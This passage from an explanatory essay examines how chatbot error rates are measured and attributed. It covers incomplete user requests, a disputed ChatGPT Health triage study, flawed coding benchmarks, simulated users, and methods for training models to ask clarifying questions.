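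One of the judged examples shows how hard it can be to assign fault. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a group of teachers. The reply was generic and too long, and the model hadn't asked about the grade or subject. The analysis found no gap in the model's knowledge and predicted that a better model would also write something plausible instead of asking. That prediction may be right about the missing question, but a better model could at least keep to 75 words.

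In the other example, a user asked whether a new employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The model confidently answered yes without mentioning the minimum period of employment that, according to the analysis, is required. The analysis predicted that even a newer model that had learned the rule would still sound confident. But if that model stated the rule, the user would get the right answer despite the confident manner.

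Potts and Sudhof dropped both percentages from the revised paper and ran a direct test instead. They took 2,000 conversations in which the user had sent only one message and gave those messages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The old replies had failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models' replies failed less than 10% of the time. Under the earlier estimates, about 86% of the failures (0.91 × 0.94) should have persisted, for a failure rate of about 36%. The earlier estimates also covered longer conversations, but the difference is large enough to cast serious doubt on them.

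Guessing decreased less than the failures did. The old models answered without asking a needed clarifying question in 39.5% of the conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 21.7%. Sonnet also supplied more than the user asked for in 27.9% of its replies, compared with 17.2% for the old models.

The true improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the replies, including its own. Potts and Sudhof argue that the model can reliably find failures in the old conversations because it is far more capable than the models that produced them, but it has no such advantage over itself or GPT-5.4.

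The test also probably misses many of the failures that incomplete requests cause, because a single message can't reveal a need that the user left out. If Maya types "Which smart lock should I buy?" and never writes again, a judge without information about the neighbour will probably accept a sensible recommendation for a phone lock. The test is also poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that failures remain mostly invisible, because none of these users could react to the new replies.

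### Asking the users

Asking the person who wrote the request can reveal what a transcript leaves out. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this and tried it for two weeks with 26 college students who used ChatGPT as usual. After a conversation, students could submit a link to it with a description, its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Two researchers read the notes and then the transcripts. They counted a failure only if the note or rating indicated that the student hadn't reached their goal.

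Students rated their conversations 4.19 on average, yet 45 of the 194 that the researchers analysed (23%) failed. In 15 of the failures, the model answered a different question from the one the student meant, which was the most common identifiable problem. Ten conversations never reached a usable result despite repeated attempts, and seven contained factual errors. In another 11, the student was dissatisfied but the researchers couldn't tell why.

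One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4. The transcript looked productive, but in a note the student described the replies as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". The student had noticed these errors but didn't object to them in the chat, so from the transcript alone, the student would seem to have missed them.

Unlike a model's labels, the notes record what the student wanted, but they leave out any error the student didn't notice, so the count of seven factual errors is a minimum. Students also chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. The rates of 23%, 50% and 63% from the three studies therefore measure different things and are not competing estimates of how often chatbots fail.

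The three studies would also classify the same event differently. Shao and colleagues would probably attribute the problem in the Night King conversation to both parties. Potts and Sudhof would call it a visible failure, because the user corrected the model. Ojewale and colleagues would count it as a misinterpretation by the model, or as no failure at all if the user was happy with the second script. They have no category for a request that left something out. When one student called some brainstormed ideas "really generic" and said the model "doesn't actually know much about me", the researchers recorded unexplained dissatisfaction, although the student had arguably explained it.

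### Crediting the same errors to both

Attributing an error to the user or the model partly means claiming that it wouldn't have happened if that party had acted differently. For many errors this is true of both, so even perfect labels wouldn't divide failures neatly between them.

Recall the invented model that errs on 5% of complete requests and 40% of incomplete ones, and the group whose observed error rate was 15.5%. Either side could bring that rate down:

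| | Users leave 30% of requests incomplete | Users complete every request |
|---|---|---|
| Model errs on 40% of incomplete requests | 15.5% | 5% |
| Model handles incomplete requests as well as complete ones | 5% | 5% |

Either change alone removes 10.5 points of error, and making both removes no more than that because they fix the same errors. The user and the model can therefore each be blamed for 68% of the errors, so the two shares add up to about 135%.

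Rearranging the earlier formula for this example, where *c* is the share of complete requests, shows why there is no natural way to split these errors:

Observed error rate = 0.05 + 0.35 × (1 − *c*)

The 0.35 is the extra risk of error when a request is incomplete, which depends on the model. The share of incomplete requests, 1 − *c*, depends on the users. The extra errors are the product of these two numbers, so there are none if either is zero. Splitting the extra errors evenly between users and model, at 5.25 points each, would be a convention for dividing blame that no measurement supports.

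The remaining 5 points come from errors on complete requests, so better requests can't remove them. A model that never made a mistake would remove all 15.5 points, raising the model's share of the errors from 68% to 100%. The percentage of errors blamed on the model therefore means little unless we know which better model it is being compared with.

Partial improvements overlap too. If users completed half of their incomplete requests, the error rate would fall by 5.25 points. Halving the model's extra risk on incomplete requests would lower it by the same amount. Both changes together would lower it by 7.9 points, less than the 10.5 points from adding the two separate reductions.

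This overlap appears in real data from Choi and colleagues' study of Korean questions. GPT-5 Nano scored 21.2% on the original questions. Making the questions explicit raised the score by 21.7 points, and giving the original questions to the larger GPT-5 raised it by 26.8 points. Both changes together raised it by 36.4 points, less than the 48.5 points that the separate gains add up to. About 12 points could therefore be credited either to the clearer questions or to the stronger model.

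The Stanford percentages add up to 100% only because shared cases have their own category. Adding that category to each side gives the user a part in 61.4% of the conversations with friction and the model a part in 80.6%. The labels record where the trouble seemed to start, and nobody reran the conversations with anything changed, so the 61.4% doesn't show how much friction better requests could have prevented. A clarifying question from the model might have prevented some of the friction that the labels assign to users alone. Users might have avoided some of the friction assigned to the model alone if they had known, for example, that it couldn't open a link.

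Labels like these also involve a judgement about what the user and the model should have done. Error rates can't settle who is responsible for a failure, because that is a moral and legal question. Someone deciding what to change needs only to compare the errors with and without that change. A developer can give the same incomplete requests to a model that asks clarifying questions and to one that doesn't, and a teacher can compare students who have learned to write fuller requests with students who haven't. Both may correctly find that their own remedy prevents most of the errors.

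## When is a reported error rate a product of the test?

Comparing error counts with and without a change works only if the test counts errors properly. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot Maya's question, "Which smart lock should I buy?", and marks every answer without a keypad as wrong. The chatbot will often fail, mainly because the researcher never mentioned a keypad. Tests can also create or hide errors by restricting how a model may answer, marking sound answers wrong, or relying on a handful of unusual cases. Several of these problems came up in a 2026 dispute about a health chatbot.

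### Four cases behind one percentage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or mentioned a friend who thought the symptoms were nothing serious.

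Three physicians on the team set the right level of urgency for each vignette:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Where only D was acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level, which doctors call under-triage, in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it.

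Those 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions. Two describe a 36-year-old man with asthma who has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other two describe a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis case in 5 of 32, so the 51.6% is the average of 87.5% and 15.6%.

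Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and all 128 of its responses were correct. Including them gives 33 failures in 192 responses, or 17%. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, explains in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but often misjudged how long a patient could wait when the danger depended on time. That finding is useful for one kind of emergency, but neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the chatbot fails in emergencies generally, because the researchers did not sample their cases from the emergencies that people bring to it.

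### One letter and no questions

Every request in the test came with the same instructions. The chatbot had to rely only on the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that this design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but one of the journal's referees made much the same point before publication. The referee wrote in the study's *Peer Review File* that the prompts didn't seem representative of real patients, suggested letting the chatbot answer freely, and worried that a major claim depended on four vignettes.

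Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed letters make the results reproducible, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also said they hadn't tried any other wording of the instructions. They mainly argued that real users give less complete information than a tidy vignette contains, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with them.

The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that incomplete messages lead to errors. But the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues also removed the chance real users have to answer a question. These two differences have opposite effects on the error rate, and the study doesn't show which effect is larger. In their answer to another referee, Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that only tests with natural messages can settle this.

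### New cases in patients' words

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, a team led from Macquarie University in Sydney, ran such tests in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their first study used 17 new scenarios that language models drafted under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions like those of the original study. This rose to 70.1% when the models received messages in a patient's style and could answer freely, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding.

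The effect was much larger in one asthma case, where the researchers changed only the form of the answer and ran each version 25 times per model. When the models answered in their own words, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, while the two Claude models chose it every time.

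An early version of the paper concluded that the format of the test, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The asthma result supports this conclusion for three models and one case. The overall gain of 6.4 points is weaker evidence, because the natural condition removed both the exam instructions and a separate system prompt (standing instructions to the model). The new cases also differed from the originals. In the new ketoacidosis case, the patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, which made the emergency much easier to recognise than in the original.

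### The original cases in four formats

The second study fixed most of these problems. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the 60 original vignettes, each in its reference variant (a white man with no obstacles and no friend's opinion). A model rewrote each one as a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician then checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Six models answered the original and the rewritten messages, either with a letter or freely. These are the shares of answers at an acceptable level:

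| | Answer with a letter | Answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The most natural combination, a patient's message with a free-form answer, scored lowest. The same message scored highest when the model had to answer with a letter. The researchers now say their earlier claim that natural interaction restores triage performance doesn't hold in general, and the revised title includes the phrase "not *only* model capability".

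On the same 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% in the original study, close to the other models' 81.8%. The results on the four emergency vignettes differ far more. This table shows how many responses counted as under-triage:

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
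|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

(Two language models converted the free answers to letters and sometimes disagreed, hence "4 or 5".)

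The 50.0% for free answers is close to the original 51.6%, but it doesn't replicate that result because the failures come from different cases. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged ketoacidosis when it saw only the symptoms, whereas free answers to that vignette account for a large part of the six models' failures.

The free answers counted as under-triage were also less alarming than that label suggests. They typically said that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for "today", and the judging models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored such answers C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every under-triaged free answer on these four vignettes got a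 C.

By a keyword count, 60% of the free answers made the decision depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real chat, the patient could reply with a glucose reading and get firmer advice. But "go if your ketones are high" is less safe than "go now" for a patient who can't test, skips the second half of the reply or doesn't write back. A test that stops after one message can't measure how often these problems occur.

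### Did the model fail, or did the test?

The format clearly changes the measured rate, but it can't explain everything. On the asthma vignette with findings, the six models chose D in all 12 runs with the original instructions, while ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 variants, including the reference variant that the six models saw. Since the wording and the letters were the same, the difference probably comes from the model or from how OpenAI had set up the product. At the time, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models in its family.

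Physicians disagree about whether C is a mistake in the asthma cases. The physician who audited the Macquarie results didn't accept D as the only correct answer, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The three physicians who assigned the original labels had agreed closely with one another and cited clinical guidelines, and Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. All four physicians were authors on the papers in dispute, so an independent panel would help.

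The drop from 51.6% to 16.7% also exaggerates the effect of changing models, because the second study left out 15 of the 16 variants, some of which are harder. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for symptoms-only ketoacidosis in all eight variants without a friend's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included a friend's opinion. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the 16.7% with ChatGPT Health's result on the four reference variants, where it failed once. That comparison is very fragile, because on the symptoms-only asthma vignette, the reference variant happened to be the only one of 16 in which ChatGPT Health chose D.

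The second study has a further limit, which it acknowledges. It asked the models again in each format instead of scoring the same answers in two ways, so a model may have changed its recommendation as well as the form of its answer. The format with the patient's wording and a letter also banned any explanation, while the original format required one.

So the claims that "ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies" and that "it would be fine in normal use" both go well beyond the evidence. The original study gives good reason to worry about emergencies that build up gradually, especially asthma attacks. Neither paper shows whether a real person having such an attack would reach hospital later because of the chatbot.

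### Requirements the model never saw

A model can also fail a test for leaving out something that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 planning tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group. Sometimes the model had enough information to choose, and sometimes it had to ask a question first. When no apartment met every requirement, it had to propose relaxing one requirement and name the apartment that would then fit.

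GPT-6 Astra made the right kind of decision in 92.6% of the tasks, but the scoring program accepted only 50.8% of its full answers. In 720 tasks, the right decision was to relax a requirement. GPT-6 Astra made that decision every time, but the program rejected all 720 answers. None had an entry in the field that the program checked for the final choice. Some of the answers the researchers inspected gave the choice in a different field, and the instructions hadn't consistently specified which field to use.

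If the program had accepted all 720, the score would have been 67.5%, so the mismatch accounts for up to 16.7 of the 41.8 points between the two scores. A similar problem affected Gemini 3.1 Pro in a two-step version of the test. It wrapped 501 of its 540 first replies in code-formatting marks. The program couldn't read those replies, so it never sent the second message.

When Li and colleagues spelled out the required response, the models' decisions changed. The researchers used 540 pairs of similar tasks, in which one task needed a question or a relaxed requirement and the other didn't. GPT-6 Astra decided both tasks correctly in 76.7% of pairs with the original instructions and in 98.3% with the explicit ones. The researchers had to run the test again to measure this change, because re-marking the old answers with a more forgiving program couldn't show what the models would decide under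 the explicit instructions.

The higher figure isn't necessarily the true one either. A list of what each kind of answer must contain may remind the model to consider every option, and an ordinary user wouldn't supply such a list. The test with explicit instructions better predicts how the model will perform in software that always sends them.

### Coding tests that reject working code

Hidden requirements are a well-documented problem in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. For each task, a model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

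In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, of two main kinds:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the fix. One description asks a tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix with a differently named function fails.
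- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

Real projects also have unwritten requirements, and a good programmer infers many of them from the surrounding code. But nobody could infer an arbitrary function name, and a colleague who got it wrong would quickly change it once told.

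The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, and is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Even so, faults like these matter more as models improve. Let *f* be the share of tasks that no correct answer can pass and *e* the model's error rate on the sound tasks. Then:

Reported error rate = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*

With *f* at 16.4%:

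| Error rate on sound tasks | Reported error rate | Share of failures on faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.2% | 28% |
| 20% | 33.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 20.6% | 80% |

Most of a weak model's reported failures are its own mistakes, but as the model improves, the test comes to cause most of them. When a model's real error rate drops by three quarters, from 20% to 5%, its reported error rate falls by little more than a third.

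The formula assumes no model passes a faulty task, but some do. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. A model trained on material from a project can therefore meet hidden requirements that an equally capable model without that training would miss.

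OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI reports that an automated review flagged 27.4% of its 731 tasks as broken and that human reviewers identified 34.1%. According to The Decoder, the company has withdrawn its endorsement. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if a third of the tasks rejected every correct answer. Some of the broken tasks must be passable, perhaps because their tests check too little. Such faults make a model look better than it is, so one can't correct its score by subtracting the broken tasks from the model's failures.

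Deciding that a test is unfair takes judgement, but auditors have found ways to make it less subjective. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. When a model flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the description but differed in the detail in question. The auditors then ran the tests on this fix to see whether it passed. They also tried to repair faulty tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded, because a repaired task had to pass the whole audit again without giving away the solution.

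Reading only the tasks can miss faults that show up in failed attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which cut the benchmark from 731 tasks to 642, used one model to compare each task's description with its tests. Another model read the failed attempts of four coding agents and attributed each failure to the agent or to the task. The second model flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed.

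### Simulated users

When a test lets the model ask questions, researchers often use a simulated user to answer them because it costs little and can hold thousands of conversations. The simulated user usually starts with a written description of the case and can repeat any part of it, while a real patient may describe a symptom misleadingly or leave before the model has asked about it.

Testing with simulated users instead of real people can change both the information the model receives and what users do with its answer. Suppose 65% of real people get a correct answer from a chatbot and 75% of those people follow it. About 49% end up with the right result. If simulated users get a correct answer 90% of the time and follow it 95% of the time, the same chatbot scores about 86%.

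In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues compared real conversations with simulated ones in which language models played the participants. The simulated conversations didn't predict the failures that occurred with real people.

Simulated users can also make a model look worse. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, for example, they never objected to a wrong assumption. Whether a simulation overstates or understates the error rate depends on which human habits it leaves out, so no general correction is possible.

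Training simulated users on real conversations may help. When Chang and colleagues trained one on part of the data from their exam-question experiment, its estimates of how people would score on new questions followed the real scores more closely. This shows that a simulation can learn how a group of people behaves on one kind of task, but it would need to be compared with frightened patients before anyone used it to stand in for them. A simulated user might also rank two chatbots correctly while getting both error rates wrong, which would be enough to choose between them but not to tell the public how safe they are.

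Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer scripts, in which someone writes the patient's answers in advance so that every model that asks about a fever gets the same reply. They call a scripted test the most important experiment missing from the field, including from their own work. It would show whether a model asks the right questions and uses the answers, but not what real patients forget, because the script's author decides what the patient knows.

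### What an evaluation should report

An error rate is easier to interpret when the sentence that reports it includes the test conditions. Instead of "52% of emergencies", the triage result might read: "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis, when it had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions."

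The number of separate cases matters more than the number of responses. If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the usual margin of error would be about 12 points either way. But they came from two conditions, with rates of 88% and 16%, so replacing one condition could change the overall rate by much more than 12 points.

A test that uses only one set of instructions can't measure how the format affects the results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend reporting results for more than one wording and more than one form of answer, and testing the answer instructions separately from the cases. They also recommend separate results for cases with and without medical findings. Instructions other than those forcing a letter answer need testing too. When they added an instruction to reason like an experienced clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the rewritten vignettes and Gemini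 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. They ran each case only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Readers also need to know who decided what counts as right, how often the judges disagreed, and whether anyone checked if answers marked wrong were sound. The scoring rule alone can double an error rate. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5's advice on respiratory problems matched the reference level exactly in 77.3% of responses, an error rate of 22.7%. When the researchers also accepted alternatives they had approved in advance, 88.7% of responses were correct and the error rate fell to 11.3%. Only 4.7% of responses recommended care that was not urgent enough, the figure that matters most to someone worried about missed emergencies.

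A model's stated confidence can't replace these checks. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a similar format with four letters and a confidence rating. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times and reported high confidence every time.

A study that reports an error rate should say who wrote the requests and who acted on the answers. If researchers wrote the requests and nobody acted on the answers, the error rate is for the model under those conditions. To make a claim about the public, researchers need records of what ordinary people asked, what the chatbot told them and what they decided to do.

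## How much of the burden can the system take over?

Maya can leave out the keypad and still end up with the right lock if the chatbot deals sensibly with the gap in her request. It has five options:

- Guess: recommend a lock that opens by phone, which suits most people.
- State the assumption: recommend the same lock, but add "if everyone who needs to get in has a smartphone".
- Answer several readings: recommend one phone lock and one keypad lock.
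- Ask a clarifying question: "Does everyone who needs to get in have a smartphone?"
- Look it up: search earlier conversations, or files that Maya has shared.

The system saves Maya the most work by looking the fact up, but it can do this only if the fact is written down somewhere. Answering several readings of her question works well when one thing is unclear and has two possible values. Three such unknowns give eight combinations, so the reply becomes a long list of cases.

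### When is a question worth asking?

A question takes up the user's time even when the guess would have been right. The system should therefore ask when:

Chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose 20% of the people who send Maya's message need a keypad, and a question takes one minute to read and answer. If the wrong lock takes two hours to return and replace, guessing wastes an average of 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, so the system should ask. If someone wants a short birthday message instead, and a wrong guess wastes only three minutes, guessing wastes an average of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes, which is less time than the question would take.

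Suppose the system states its assumption, which takes 0.1 minutes to read. Users notice half of wrong assumptions and need one minute to correct each one. For the lock, they lose an average of 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 120) = 12.2 minutes.

| Average cost in minutes | Lock | Birthday message |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 24 | 0.6 |
| State the assumption | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

Asking about the lock is better than guessing silently if the guess has more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong (1 ÷ 120). For the birthday message, the chance has to be above 33% (1 ÷ 3). When a mistake would be serious, a system should ask even if it is fairly sure.

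The example assumes that the user's answer always solves the problem. If Maya doesn't know whether her neighbour has a smartphone, asking her takes a minute and may achieve nothing. Questions can also make people less careful with the reply, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. A system can't account for any of these drawbacks until it detects that something is missing.

### Removing facts from long tasks

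A model's questions are more disruptive when it is working as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own, because the work may stop until somebody replies. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle missing facts in such tasks, using tasks from three existing benchmarks that cover programming, office work in a simulated company and the use of online tools.

A language model divided each task's instructions into separate pieces of information, such as the goal, a limit or the name of a file. It scored each piece from 0 to 1 for how critical it was and for how easily an agent could guess it. The two scores gave each piece a priority:

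Priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A file name scores 1 if the task depends on it and nobody could guess it, and 0 if it is equally important but obvious from the rest of the instructions. The researchers removed one or two pieces per task and ran agents on what remained. They sorted the results by whether the agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably filled the gap. The final set contains 285 incomplete tasks.

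Agents attempted each task three times without help, and three times with a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing facts. These are the shares of 100 online-tool tasks that each model completed in at least one of its three attempts:

| Model | Full instructions | Facts missing | Facts missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
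| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss. The loss is partly due to how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models in the table could complete with full instructions, and half of the versions with incomplete instructions were ones that agents had always failed.

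On the programming tasks, the models differed widely in how readily they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. A model that judged the conversations found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of those in which it asked anything. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 8%, but it asked too little in 31% of its conversations.

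Agents may handle a vague phrase worse than an omission. When the researchers replaced a fact with words such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the fact could make the gap easier to notice.

Pu and colleagues also hold that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of asking, but they didn't put a figure on that cost. Instead, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was:

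| What the model was told | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 124 questions to the busy user added an average of about 0.13 points each. Going from 186 questions to 266 added about 0.03 points per extra question, and that difference is small enough that chance might explain it. Whether the 80 extra questions were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time.

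The model was partly successful at asking questions when they mattered. It asked most often (0.99 questions per attempt) when the missing fact was essential and the user was waiting, and least often (0.22) when it could fill the gap itself and the user was busy. But the simulated user always had the answer, so real users would probably recover less of the loss.

### Training models to look beyond the next reply

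Training is part of the reason models guess what a user means instead of asking. Developers commonly have people or another model rate single replies, then adjust the model they are training to produce replies that score well. A clarifying question leaves the task unfinished, so it tends to score worse than a complete answer based on a guess.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides a program that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks how the user wants the text split. A model rated the program as more helpful than the question. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program.

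Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards. A simulated user continues the conversation from each possible reply for a few turns, and the reply's score is:

Reward = average over the simulated continuations of (task success − penalty for length + rating of the interaction)

The question now scores much higher, because the simulated user answers it and the model then writes the right program.

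Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the original model when it was instructed to ask questions. The scores were low. On difficult maths problems, accuracy was 11.0% for the original model, 12.5% with the instruction and 16.5% after training.

They also had 201 people write a document, such as a blog post or a personal statement, with one of the three versions of the model. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original and took 10.4% less time. People took longest with the version that was only instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Participants rated their own documents, so the study provides little evidence about errors.

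The training also made the model ask more needless questions. On a test with both ambiguous and clear questions, these were the results:

| | Original Llama 3.1 8B | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the question was ambiguous | 16.3% | 52.8% |
| Answered directly when the question was clear | 90.4% | 72.3% |

The trained model made the right choice 36.6 percentage points more often on ambiguous questions and 18.1 points less often on clear ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the training helps only when more than about 33% of requests are ambiguous (18.1 ÷ 54.7). If a wrong guess is twice as bad as a needless question, the threshold falls to about 20%.

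*Found in Conversation* describes a different method, meant to reduce the accuracy models lose when a task arrives over several messages. In the first of its two stages, the model learns from sample conversations to wait or ask for missing details until it has everything it needs. This stage raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths problems given in pieces from 44.7% to 55.6%, but it also left models too reluctant to answer.

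The second stage trains one copy of the model to match another copy's final answer. The copy being trained goes through the conversation, while the other sees the whole problem as a list in a single message. This raised accuracy to 71.7%, about the same as the original model's accuracy with the list. Across five models, the two stages recovered between 75% and 100% of the accuracy lost on maths problems. Simply instructing the models to wait for all the information helped little or made them worse.

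The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, recovered all of its loss, but its accuracy on problems given as a list in one message fell from 60.2% to 52.6%. The researchers suggest that a model this small has too little spare capacity to learn the new behaviour without losing some of the old. The four larger models stayed within 4.4 points of their original scores on problems given in one message.

All five models were small by current standards, and the simulated user was cooperative. In a preliminary test, the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before when the user gave some false values and later corrected them. But the method relies on the user eventually supplying the missing facts. If Maya never mentions her neighbour, the model has to ask a question that leads her to do so.

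### Rewriting requests and remembering users

A system can also rewrite a request before answering it, which can help when the request already contains the information the model needs. Dubois and colleagues, for example, reduced sycophancy by having a model turn users' assertions into questions. But rewriting Maya's message can't reveal whether her neighbour has a smartphone. If the system changes it to "Recommend a smart lock that opens by phone", it turns a guess into an instruction, and nothing in the new request shows the answering model that it was a guess.

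Rewriting can also damage a request that was already clear, as happened when GPT-4 rewrote people's descriptions in the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues. If the system showed people the new version before acting on it, they could correct it, much as they can correct a stated assumption.

Memory can supply facts that the request leaves out. If Maya mentioned last month that her neighbour has no smartphone, a chatbot that remembers this can recommend a keypad without asking. But the chatbot can also apply a remembered fact to the wrong situation. If she once chose a phone-operated lock for her office and the chatbot treats that as a general preference, it will recommend the wrong lock for her home, and she may not realise why.

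One way to limit this risk is for the system to check remembered facts with the user according to how much harm a mistake would do. Maya should get a chance to correct a memory that determines which lock she buys, whereas a mistake about her favourite colour hardly matters.

### When the reply needs explaining

An agent may do the work correctly and still leave the user with some of the burden, because the user can't understand its report. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied 480 replies from eight models working on research and business projects. They gave a model acting as the reader only what the user had seen. It listed the questions the user would need answered to understand each reply, then searched for the answers in the reply, the user's files and the earlier conversation.

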